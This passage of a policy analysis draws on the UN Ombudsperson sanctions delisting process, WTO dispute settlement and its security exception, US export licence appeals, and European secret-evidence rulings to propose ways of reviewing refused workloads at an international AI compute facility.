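The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction because the sanctions are meant to prevent attacks, not to punish. A national court's judgment can be relevant, but the Ombudsperson looks at the information behind it and can draw different conclusions. A person can therefore come off the list despite a conviction or stay on it without one.

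The review covers the merits, but it is not an appeal against the original decision. The Ombudsperson considers only what the office gathered during the petition and makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it added the name. Malanjum points out that the committee had heard nothing from the petitioner at that stage, so the case may understandably look weaker once the petitioner answers it.

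A compute reviewer could likewise ask whether a workload looks dangerous now, given any dataset the applicant has dropped or safeguard it has added. The reviewer could then overturn a refusal without finding that the screeners had made a mistake, which might make them less defensive. But nobody would examine why a bad refusal happened, so the next applicant might get one too.

Petitioners start with a public summary of the reasons for their listing and learn more during the dialogue. Malanjum holds that a fair process must let them know the core of the information against them and respond to it. In practice, how much they learn depends on what each government lets the Ombudsperson disclose. Unlike some national courts, the procedure provides no special advocates and guarantees no gist of secret evidence, so petitioners rely on the Ombudsperson to find weaknesses in whatever is withheld.

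After the decision, the petitioner receives a copy of the comprehensive report with sensitive passages blacked out. The office and the committee began doing this in 2021, and the 2024 resolution required it, replacing an earlier provision for a summary of the analysis. Malanjum says the redactions address only security concerns and leave a nearly complete account of the information and the reasoning. Petitioners therefore receive far more than Oman did from the Green Climate Fund's Board.

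But the petitioner receives the redacted report too late to affect the result. In the four recent cases with a recorded date, it arrived 13 to 26 days after the decision. Governments that supplied information get the report as soon as it goes to the committee, and they can raise questions before the committee meets. A petitioner who finds an error can only apply again, and the Ombudsperson accepts a repeat petition only if it contains relevant new information. Malanjum returned one during the six months to March 2025 because it contained none.

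Repeat petitioners may also end up rebutting allegations that an earlier review did not support, if the committee leaves them in the public summary of reasons. Malanjum's reports assess this summary, and he has repeatedly asked the committee to update it based on his reports when a name stays on the list. A compute facility could avoid this problem by sending a corrected statement of reasons after every unsuccessful appeal.

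### What the removal rate means

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announces another removal through the Ombudsperson on 9 June 2025, which brings the totals to at least 73 petitions granted out of 106 decided.

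The 69% success rate does not measure how often the committee listed people by mistake. Some successful petitioners may have belonged on the list when the committee added them but later cut their ties with terrorism. Others may have succeeded because a government would not share its evidence. People with strong cases are also more likely to apply, and someone who fails once and succeeds later counts as both a refusal and a removal.

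The rate is even weaker evidence about people who never apply. Malanjum accepted only one new petition in the year to the end of March 2025, and he thinks many people on the list do not know the office exists. Before the 2024 renewal, he proposed sending every new name to the Ombudsperson automatically after a set period. A compute facility that automatically sent all its refusals, or a random sample of them, for review would learn far more about how often its screeners were wrong than it could from appeals alone.

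The committee also removes people from the list without the Ombudsperson's involvement. On 24 October 2026, it removed three people at the request of the state that had proposed listing them, according to an announcement reproduced on the sanctions news site Mr. Sanctions, *October 26, 2026* (2026). All three had been listed for their roles in the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group that was no longer on the list. One had been listed since 2014 and had remained on the list after reviews in 2020 and 2024. The Ombudsperson's figures don't include these removals.

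### An independent reviewer on a consultant's contract

Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, criticised the office in 2012 because it could not decide on removals or compel governments to provide information. He also thought the process fell short of international due process standards, according to the Charity & Security Network, which follows how security rules affect charities. He was writing after the Council had reversed the default, so his objection was partly one of principle, because the committee that imposed the sanctions can still decide to keep them, however rarely it overrides the Ombudsperson.

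Malanjum himself complained about administrative arrangements. The UN engaged him as a consultant, and he did not have the final say over his office's spending. The same part of the Secretariat ran both his office and the committee whose decisions he reviewed. As a consultant, he could not carry the UN travel document that his own staff used, and officials in several countries did not recognise the certificate he carried instead.

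The Secretariat replied that it has taken informal steps since 2016 to protect the office, including a commitment that the office's staff will work on nothing else. Malanjum acknowledged that this helped but pointed out that it depended on the goodwill of current officials. He wanted a different employment status that would give the Ombudsperson authority over staff. The committee had considered that idea in 2016 without reaching agreement, and the 2024 resolution only asked the Secretariat to strengthen the office further.

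There is no sign that these arrangements led anyone to interfere in a case. Malanjum told the committee that nobody had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to do his work (United Nations, 2023). The better argument for reform is that petitioners cannot verify this, and that a future Ombudsperson might be easier to pressure.

The office also depends heavily on one person. In June 2024, the Secretary-General reappointed Malanjum until February 2027, the longest term the rules allowed (Guterres, 2024, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*). Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective 1 October, to give the UN time to find a successor without leaving a gap. He had already warned that the office had no deputy to protect its staff's independence during a vacancy. It is unclear whether the post has had a permanent holder since he left.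 The founders of a compute facility could address most of these problems in the treaty by giving the reviewer a fixed term, a separate budget and a deputy who can decide cases.

### The Focal Point for everyone else

The Ombudsperson covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People under other UN sanctions, such as those on South Sudan or North Korea, have to use the Focal Point for Delisting, which the Council created in 2006. People listed for links to the Taliban lost access to the Ombudsperson in June 2011, when the Council moved them to a separate list. On the same day, it gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend removals.

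Under its original rules, the Focal Point only forwarded a request to the governments concerned and told the petitioner the result. It did not investigate or make a recommendation. If those governments did not respond, any committee member had a month to propose removal, and the request failed automatically if none did. A request could therefore fail after governments simply did not respond, whereas Malanjum would not hold a government's silence against a petitioner.

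The Council strengthened the Focal Point in July 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the Council told the other sanctions committees to revise their guidelines. The Secretary-General now appoints the Focal Point in consultation with a Council working group, and the delisting procedure is more thorough. The Secretariat told a UN budget committee that the reform aimed to improve due process significantly. But the reform did not extend the Ombudsperson's default rule to the other lists, so a name still stays on them if the committee fails to agree on removing it.

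Governments have some reason to treat the lists differently. Sanctions connected to a particular war often target ministers or commanders, and the Council may want to lift them as part of a peace settlement instead of on a reviewer's advice. Someone listed by mistake would find that argument harder to accept, because their bank account is frozen either way. A compute facility could create the same inequality if it offered a full review of refusals based on misuse but a weaker one for refusals based on a member's national security. Its screeners would then have a reason to classify doubtful cases as national security refusals.

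## WTO dispute settlement and restrictions justified by security

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit tariffs and other barriers to each other's trade. A government that thinks another has broken those agreements can ask a panel, usually of three people, to rule on its complaint. Governments sometimes defend a trade barrier by claiming that their security requires it, and panels have had to decide how much of that claim they may examine. A review body would face the same problem if a member state blocked a workload at a pooled compute facility and called it a security threat.

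The WTO probably could not hear an applicant's case. Its panels judge government measures, and a facility owned by several states would not be a WTO member. A government might be able to complain if another government restricted sales of chips or cloud services. But the WTO is relevant here mainly as a model.

### Only governments can complain

Only a WTO member can start a dispute under the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, and it must first consider whether a case "would be fruitful". A company or researcher therefore has to persuade a government to act, and a government that itself restricts technology on security grounds may not want to help create a precedent for reviewing such restrictions.

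The government also controls the case once it begins. It can suspend the panel's work for up to a year or settle at any point, and a settlement acceptable to both sides is the preferred outcome under the rules. If a government brought a case because one of its universities was denied computing time, the case could therefore end in a deal that gave computing time to a different laboratory.

The WTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, must provide a qualified legal expert to any developing country that asks for one. A developing country in a dispute with a richer one can also insist that at least one panelist come from a developing country. Both rules would suit a compute facility, since the states that depend on it most may have the fewest lawyers.

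### From complaint to retaliation

A dispute begins with consultations, which are confidential talks between the two governments. If these fail, the complaining government can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The other government can block the first request but not the second, because the panel then goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it.

Citizens of the governments in dispute cannot serve on the panel unless both sides consent. If the two sides cannot agree on panelists, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. A compute treaty would need a similar rule, because otherwise a state could avoid review by rejecting every proposed panelist.

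The panel receives written arguments, normally meets the parties twice, and shows them a draft before finishing its report. It can also ask a group of outside scientists for an advisory report, so trade lawyers would not have to judge the biology alone in a dispute about viruses.

Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. If the complaining government wins, the other government must bring its measure into line with the agreements, and usually gets a "reasonable period" to do so. If it does not, the two sides negotiate compensation. If they cannot agree, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own trade barriers.

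Ukraine's complaint about Russian transit restrictions shows how far the timetable can slip.

| Stage | Time in the rules | Ukraine's case against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations before a panel request | 60 days, or 20 if urgent | 148 days |
| Choosing the panelists | 20 days, plus 10 if the Director-General has to choose | 77 days |
| Panel's work, up to the final report to the parties | 6 months, or 3 if urgent | Almost 22 months |
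| Appeal | 60 days, and never more than 90 | No appeal |
| Compliance | Normally no more than 15 months | Not needed, because Russia won |

According to the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016 and the panel circulated its report to WTO members in April 2019. WTO rules allow at most nine months between setting up a panel and circulating its report, but this panel took more than two years.

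A case that goes through an appeal and a full compliance period takes about 29 months from the first request, even if it stays on schedule. Howse, a law professor at New York University, estimates in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that a dispute could take up to three years with a working Appellate Body. He asks what point there would have been in litigating over masks and medical goods during the pandemic.

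The shorter time limits for urgent cases apply to perishable goods, among other things. A compute treaty could apply similar limits to AI experiments, because they also lose value when delayed. But missing a deadline would need to have consequences, such as a provisional grant of computing time if the panel ran late. Ukraine's case shows that deadlines achieve little without them.

### The security exception

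The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) contains most of the WTO's rules on goods. Article XXI of the GATT lets a government depart from those rules by taking any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also relate to nuclear materials, to trade in arms and other supplies for armed forces, or to a "war or other emergency in international relations".

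Governments have long disagreed about how much of the provision the words "which it considers" apply to. If the words apply to all of it, the clause is what lawyers call self-judging, meaning that a government can decide for itself that an emergency exists and a panel has nothing to review. If the words apply only to whether a measure is necessary, a panel can still check whether there was an emergency.

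American negotiators argued about this among themselves in 1947. Some wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself, which is the position the United States takes now. Others feared that governments would then use the exception to escape their obligations, and they won a vote within the delegation. Later that month an American delegate explained that the exception should not be broad enough to cover "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

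### Russia wins its case, 2019

Russia had stopped trucks and trains from carrying Ukrainian goods directly across the border on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The goods had to go through Belarus instead, with special seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some altogether. Russia argued that Article XXI left the panel no power to review these restrictions. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued against review.

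The panel disagreed and held that it must decide objectively whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found that one existed because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016 and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant. A state could therefore help cause a crisis and then rely on it to justify restrictions, which would be a troubling rule for a compute facility whose members included both sides of a conflict.

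The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith. A government acting in good faith cannot, for example, relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. It must also describe the security interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give.

The restrictions then had to be a plausible way of protecting that interest. The panel required only that they not be so remote from the emergency that this was implausible, and found that they met this test. Russia could decide for itself whether it needed them. Ukraine had argued that some of the restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that these responded directly to the agreement, but considered the agreement closely connected to the wider crisis.

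This test is lenient. Russia passed it without stating its security interests explicitly, and the panel called its explanation "minimally satisfactory". But the test prevents a government from ending a case just by mentioning security.

### The United States loses, 2022

In 2018 the United States put duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a domestic law that allows trade restrictions for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained. The United States maintained that Article XXI was self-judging, but IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) points out that the United States still used its closing statements to argue that an emergency existed.

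The American evidence included statements from international meetings about global excess steelmaking capacity. In its report on China's complaint, the WTO (2022) panel found that this evidence did not establish an emergency in international relations, and recommended that the United States bring its import duties into line with the GATT. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade policy, the panels reached the same conclusion on security in all four cases.

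The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the reports the day they came out. It insisted that WTO panels cannot review national security and that the duties would stay (USTR, 2022). The United States then announced that it would appeal, as the law firm Wiley reported in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) proposes that WTO members adopt an official interpretation of the security exception under which each government would decide both whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency existed. A panel could only record that the government had invoked the exception. The paper argues that security disputes are political, and that litigating them is futile because no government will give up a measure it considers essential.

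The steel cases support the point about futility, since the United States kept its duties. But a ruling can be useful even if the loser ignores it, because other governments learn whether the security claim had any basis, and the winner may obtain compensation. Under the American proposal, a government could defend any trade barrier by invoking security. Naidu (2026) warns in *Into the Void* that this would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use.

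A compromise might be to let a government keep its restriction but require it to compensate the countries affected. WTO rules allow a "non-violation" complaint, in which a government claims that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it was entitled to expect. If the complaint succeeds, the other government can keep the measure but should agree to an adjustment, which may include compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains that the United States recommended this route in December 2024. The 2026 paper's section on security does not mention it, and the post raises the question of whether the current administration still supports it.

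A compute facility could adopt a similar rule. A state that blocked a job on security grounds would owe the applicant compensation, perhaps part of its own computing time for a different project, but would not have to reveal or prove anything about the danger. Having to compensate applicants would discourage casual objections. However, the rule would also let rich states exclude competitors as long as they compensated them, and the applicant still could not run the experiment it had planned.

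### How much of a danger finding could a panel examine?

Suppose a compute treaty copied the structure of Article XXI. A member state could block a workload if it considered this necessary for its security and the workload belonged to a listed category, such as work on viruses that infect people. In the virus example, the state then uses this rule to block the university.

A panel following the Russian case could check whether the university's job belonged to the category. If the dataset contained only plant viruses, the university would win at that point. But the check is useful only if the list's categories are narrow. A category such as "advanced AI" would include almost every job large enough to need approval.

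The state would next have to explain which interest it was protecting. Preventing a biological attack would clearly qualify, but protecting its own drug companies would not. With no war or similar crisis to make the threat obvious, the panel could demand a fairly specific explanation. It could also reject a refusal that had no plausible connection to the danger, for instance if the state also blocked the same university's climate model.

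But the panel could not decide whether refusing the job was necessary. The university might offer to drop one dataset or keep the finished model on the facility's machines, and the state could reply that only a complete refusal would be enough. For many applicants, whether the refusal was necessary would be the most important issue.

The treaty's drafters could change this by leaving out the words "which it considers". Article XX of the GATT, which covers restrictions to protect health among other things, does not contain those words, so panels applying it can decide for themselves whether a measure is necessary and whether the government had a reasonable alternative that restricted trade less. A compute treaty could use this stricter test when the facility's own staff refuse a job because of possible misuse, since the case for deferring to a sovereign state's view of its own security does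 not apply to the staff.

### Secret evidence and adverse inferences

Article XXI also lets a government withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Russia cited this provision when it declined to explain itself further. It described the emergency to the panel as a set of "hypothetical" events, then pointed to a published Ukrainian report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel could accept this because the events were common knowledge. A state that objected to a virus model would rarely have such public facts to cite.

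Each side in a WTO case sees the other's written arguments, which everyone involved must keep confidential. On request, a government must also provide a summary of its arguments that can be published. Panels can add stricter rules for commercial secrets. In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, they created a category for the most sensitive business information. Approved people could examine it under tight security, and the published reports left it out.

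Similar arrangements would help a compute panel examine trade secrets or unpublished code. But they would be a poor safeguard for dangerous science, like the World Bank's supervised reading.

If a government refuses to hand over evidence, a panel may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the evidence would have hurt that government's case. The Appellate Body confirmed this power in 1999 in *Canada – Aircraft*, a dispute about Canadian support for regional jets. Canada had refused to give the panel details of the financing for one sale. The panel declined to draw an inference against Canada, and the Appellate Body let that decision stand, although it suggested it might well have decided differently. It also held that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information, even though the rules say only that they "should".

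Panels draw adverse inferences because a party with helpful evidence would normally produce it. This reasoning is weaker for dangerous science, where screeners may withhold evidence because it is strong. The inference would be fairer if the panel first offered a safe way to see the material, such as having one cleared scientist read it at the facility. A state that refused even that would have a much weaker excuse. The Russian case did not settle whether a panel may draw an inference against a government that relies on its right to withhold security information, so a compute treaty should settle this explicitly.

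### How a losing government can block a ruling

The WTO's founders tried to stop governments from blocking rulings against them. A panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This default is even harder to overturn than the UN's default of delisting, where fifteen governments must agree to keep the sanctions. But if either side appeals, the report cannot take effect until the appeal is over.

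That rule became a loophole when the Appellate Body stopped working. Members appoint its judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments since 2016, according to Aceris Law's *WTO Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration (MPIA)* (2025). In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. The United States accused the judges of exceeding their authority. Its complaints, listed in Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024), included missed deadlines, opinions on matters that did not need deciding, and reviews of panels' factual findings.

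The Appellate Body can no longer complete appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Pahis counted 25 panel reports between 2020 and the end of 2022, and governments had appealed 18 of them into the void. Losing defendants filed 17 of those appeals. The United States filed eight, including its appeals in the four steel cases.

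The most recent prominent example is China's complaint about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that offered larger tax credits to clean energy projects using American-made materials. On 30 January 2026 a panel upheld the complaint and found that these bonus credits broke three WTO agreements. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed at a meeting on 24 February. At the same meeting it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. It did so for the 100th time later in 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal, China cannot use the favourable panel report to obtain permission to retaliate.

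Governments still bring cases, but fewer than before. Pahis found about seven new disputes a year from 2020 to 2022, down from an average of 24 a year before that. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A complaint can still put pressure on the other government and give both sides a reason to negotiate.

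A compute treaty could close the loophole by keeping appeal judges in office until their successors arrive, letting members elect judges by majority vote, or making the panel's ruling final if nobody hears an appeal within 90 days. The United States and China would probably resist any of these rules if they wanted the control that the draft AI treaty's two-member council would give them. If appointments required consensus, any member could disable the whole system over a dispute about one workload.

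### Arbitration as a substitute

In April 2020 the EU, China and 17 other WTO members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which they promised to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body could not hear them. Any WTO member can join by notifying the others, so the United States cannot veto the arrangement. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom are members, but the United States is not.

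Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. They consider only points of law necessary to resolve the dispute, and the members ask them to finish within 90 days. Their award binds both sides as soon as they issue it, without a vote by other WTO members.

Aceris Law counted two awards in the arrangement's first five years. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The arbitrators reversed one of the panel's findings against Colombia and upheld the others. In July 2025, a second group of arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad, overturning an important part of the panel's report. The two awards suggest that a second hearing can correct errors against either party. Türkiye, which was outside the arrangement, also agreed to arbitrate an appeal in a dispute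 with the EU over medicines, and the arbitrators took 90 days.

Members can still appeal into the void when their opponent has not joined, as the EU, China and Pakistan had each done by the end of 2022. Pahis explains that governments have to make the promise before a dispute, when they do not know whether they will be complaining or defending and so have reason to want a system that is fair to both sides. Once a government has lost before a panel, it gains more by blocking the result. For the same reason, a compute facility should require members to accept binding review when they join, before any of them has a refusal to defend.

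Governments can sometimes agree on procedure later, as the EU and Indonesia did in June 2026. They settled the order of the next steps in one of their disputes and allowed for arbitration of an appeal if they disagree about compliance. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also reports that Indonesia kept its right to seek retaliation.

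### Winning too late

A government that loses a WTO dispute has to change its measure, but it does not have to repay the losses the measure caused before the ruling. An exporter that sells the same product every year can still benefit because it regains its market, but a researcher who wanted to run one experiment may get no comparable benefit.

If the compute needed for an experiment falls at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a competitor could run a refused university's experiment with about 7% of the original compute after the 29 months in the WTO's timetable. The facility could then comply fully by approving the university's application, even if the experiment was no longer worth running. A ruling that changed the screening rules could still help the university's next project and other applicants.

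Compliance can also remain in dispute for years. Colombia adopted a resolution in November 2023 to carry out the ruling on frozen fries, but the EU considered it insufficient. The EU won a case about American copyright law in 2000 and was still asking for a solution at the June 2026 meeting. The latest American status report was the 246th addendum in the series.

Retaliation would rarely help an individual applicant. Its value must match the trade harm to the winning country, and the revenue from any extra tariffs goes to that country's government. Howse describes how the EU faced years of retaliation over beef hormones and bananas without complying. Antigua won permission to suspend American intellectual property rights after a dispute about online gambling, but never found a way to use that permission against such a powerful country.

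If a reviewer found a refusal unjustified, a compute facility could give the applicant priority in the next available slot and enough hours for a new experiment of similar scientific value, which would be more useful than a promise to obey its rules in future. It could also set aside hours during an appeal, so that a successful applicant would not have to go to the back of the queue after a late decision. Reserving hours would somewhat reduce other applicants' access, and a facility with little spare capacity would have to reserve them only for appeals with a realistic chance of success.

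## Export licences, national courts and secret evidence

A company can contest the US government's refusal of an export licence on its own behalf, whereas at the WTO it would need a government to bring the case. An American manufacturer that wants to sell AI chips to a laboratory abroad, for example, would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS considers the chips, their intended use and the reliability of everyone involved, and it may draw on intelligence reports. A pooled compute facility would ask much the same questions about a workload.

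### From notice of denial to appeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* gives BIS 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, although several steps, such as checks on the foreign buyer, don't count toward that limit. Other departments, including Defense, Energy and State, can review the application. A department that wants BIS to deny it has 30 days to give reasons and cite the law behind them. If the department misses that deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. A compute facility could adopt the same rule so that a member state can't delay a rival's job by not responding.

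Once BIS decides to deny a licence, it has five days to tell the exporter. Its notice must give the legal basis for the denial, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, the name of an official to talk to, and the way to appeal. It must also give the "specific considerations" behind the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, and the rules don't assign anyone outside BIS to check that limit. The list of possible changes may be more useful to an applicant than the reasons. In the virus example, the facility could offer to reconsider if the finished model stayed on its machines, and the university could accept without learning what had worried the screeners.

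The exporter has 20 days to respond to the notice. If BIS has not announced a change of mind within 45 days of the notice, the denial becomes final without another letter, so BIS can reject a detailed response by not answering it. The exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter's appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, or to another BIS official. The exporter can argue that the decision was wrong and the Under Secretary can reverse it, so this is a merits review, but it is not independent. The Under Secretary may refuse a hearing, may rely on internal reports, and has no deadline beyond a "reasonable time". The exporter gets a written decision with reasons, and it is final within the government.

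The two sets of rules also count the appeal period differently. *Part 750* starts the 45 days when the denial becomes final, while *Part 756* starts them on the date of the written notice. The exporter may receive no further notice after the first. *Part 750* deals specifically with licences, so its date probably governs. A compute treaty should use one date and state it in the refusal letter.

### The buyer and the courts

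The laboratory that wanted the chips is in a weaker position than the manufacturer. *Part 756* lets "any person directly and adversely affected" appeal, and the laboratory could argue that this includes a buyer whose purchase was blocked. But BIS sends the notice and reasons to the applicant, so the laboratory may know only what the manufacturer tells it.

The laboratory has no such argument if BIS puts it on the Entity List, because *Part 756* excludes decisions about that list. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive American goods, including many that others can buy freely. The laboratory can ask a committee of government departments to remove it, but under the procedures reproduced by CustomsMobile, the committee's answer is final and the laboratory cannot appeal to BIS. A researcher who reached a pooled facility through a cloud company or a national agency could have the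 same difficulty, unless the facility treated the researcher as an applicant.

The manufacturer's chances in court are poor as well. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing decisions from the law under which American judges normally review whether an agency acted lawfully and reasonably. An exporter can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution, but the right to due process protects people against losing life, liberty or property, and American courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A foreign laboratory with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot claim that protection.

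If a case does reach a judge, the government may submit classified evidence for the judge to read in private. The exporter never sees it, and the rules do not provide for a special advocate to argue about it on the exporter's behalf, so the judge has to find any mistakes alone.

### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

The leading American case on what the government must disclose is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In it, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on an order by President Obama that forced a company to sell wind farm property on security grounds.

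Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners. In March 2012 it bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training and bombing practice. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, examined the purchase. Ralls sent CFIUS a 25-page explanation, answered questions and gave a presentation. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and keep off the sites, and in September the President gave it 90 days to sell the companies. Judge Henderson, who wrote the court's opinion, noted that neither CFIUS nor the President had shown Ralls the evidence. The government conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were near the same airspace.

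The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could review the process behind it. The court explained that the meetings had not been enough because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2014). Due process required the government to tell Ralls what it was going to do, give it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the President decided. It did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, or the President to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions.

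The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court with instructions that Ralls receive the process it had been denied. It did not return the wind farms or stop the President from issuing the same order again. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

This precedent has two weaknesses for a refused compute applicant. First, if the screeners' whole case were classified, the applicant would receive little more than a notice. Second, Ralls won because it already owned the wind farms. The government argued that Ralls should have asked for approval before buying them, but the court answered that its property rights had vested when it completed the purchase. A university that asks for permission before running a job has no comparable property to lose. It might be better protected if the facility approved the job and then stopped it halfway.

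### How much the person must know

European courts have gone further than *Ralls* in requiring disclosure of secret grounds. The most important judgment is *A and Others v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights delivered in February 2009. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals suspected of terrorism whom Britain could not deport because they might be tortured. Eleven men challenged their detention, which for some had lasted more than three years. A special tribunal had heard their appeals, partly in closed sessions where special advocates argued for them.

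The court accepted that a state could keep some evidence secret, but held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. It found that five of the men did, because the open evidence described particular purchases, documents and meetings, with names, dates and places. Two others had seen evidence that they had raised or moved money, but not the evidence that linked the money to terrorism. Another two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to certain extremist groups. The court found that these four had not had a fair chance to answer the allegations.

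By then Parliament had replaced the detention law, so nobody was still held under it. The court awarded nine of the men between €1,700 and €3,900 each for breaches of their right to liberty. The ruling had a larger effect four months later, when Britain's highest court applied the same minimum to control orders, which put terrorism suspects under curfews and other restrictions. The Home Secretary then had to disclose a gist, a summary of the secret grounds detailed enough for the suspect to answer, or stop relying on the evidence. In at least two cases the government withdrew the control order instead.

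These examples help show what a gist would need to contain if a facility refused a job because of intelligence about the applicant. "The project has military links" is too vague, like the allegation of belonging to a group. The university could answer a more specific statement, such as that one of its biologists had worked at a particular military institute in 2024, perhaps by showing that this was someone else with the same name.

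The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less severe measure in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* in June 2013. ZZ was a French and Algerian citizen who had lived in Britain with his British wife for about fifteen years. He left for Algeria in 2005, and border officials refused him entry on security grounds when he returned the next year. The tribunal that heard his appeal gave its main reasons in a closed judgment that he could not read.

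The Court of Justice held that the government must prove that security really prevents full disclosure, and that a judge must check this independently. Even if the government proves it, the person must be told "the essence of the grounds". The government may withhold the evidence itself if showing it could endanger informants or reveal how an intelligence service works, and the judge then decides how much weight to give that evidence, as in Kadi's case. The ruling answered a question from the English Court of Appeal and did not itself let ZZ into Britain. The Court of Appeal sent his case back to the tribunal in 2014 for a new decision.

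A refused researcher could not rely on these rulings to get a gist. The Home Office withdrew the security clearance of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed discrimination. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist, because he was seeking compensation and his liberty was not at stake. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2018. Being denied compute is much closer to losing a security clearance than to being detained, so a compute treaty would have to guarantee a gist explicitly.

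Such a promise would also need a rule for cases where the facility considers the gist too dangerous to disclose. A treaty could let the review body approve a smaller or more closely supervised version of the job, instead of making the facility drop its objection.

### Inside a closed hearing

British courts have used closed hearings in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s, and the details vary a little between courts. A typical case goes like this:

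1. The government sorts its evidence into open material, which it gives to the person, and closed evidence, which it asks the court's permission to withhold.
2. A government law officer appoints a special advocate, an independent barrister with security clearance. The advocate reads the open material and talks to the person and their lawyers, asking about anything that might turn out to matter.
3. The advocate receives the closed evidence. From then on, the advocate may not discuss the case with the person unless the court gives permission, and the government can object. The person's lawyers may still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter.
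4. The advocate argues that some of the closed evidence should be open. The judge can order the government to disclose a document or a gist. A government that would rather not comply may have to abandon that part of its case.
5. The judge hears the open evidence with everyone present. The person and their own lawyers then leave, and the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses about the closed evidence.
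6. The judge writes an open judgment for everyone and a closed one for the government and the advocate.

The advocate argues for the person but does not have an ordinary client relationship with them. The person cannot choose the line of argument and will not know afterwards whether the advocate missed something.

In December 2011, most of Britain's special advocates signed a joint response to a government plan to use closed hearings in ordinary civil cases, calling the procedure inherently unfair. Their best-known complaint was that they could rarely take instructions after reading the closed evidence. An advocate who wants to ask where somebody was on a certain day must first show the question to the government, and this may reveal the defence's thinking. A judge is also unlikely to allow a question that hints at the secret evidence. In practice the advocates hardly ever asked. They also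 had no practical way to call witnesses.

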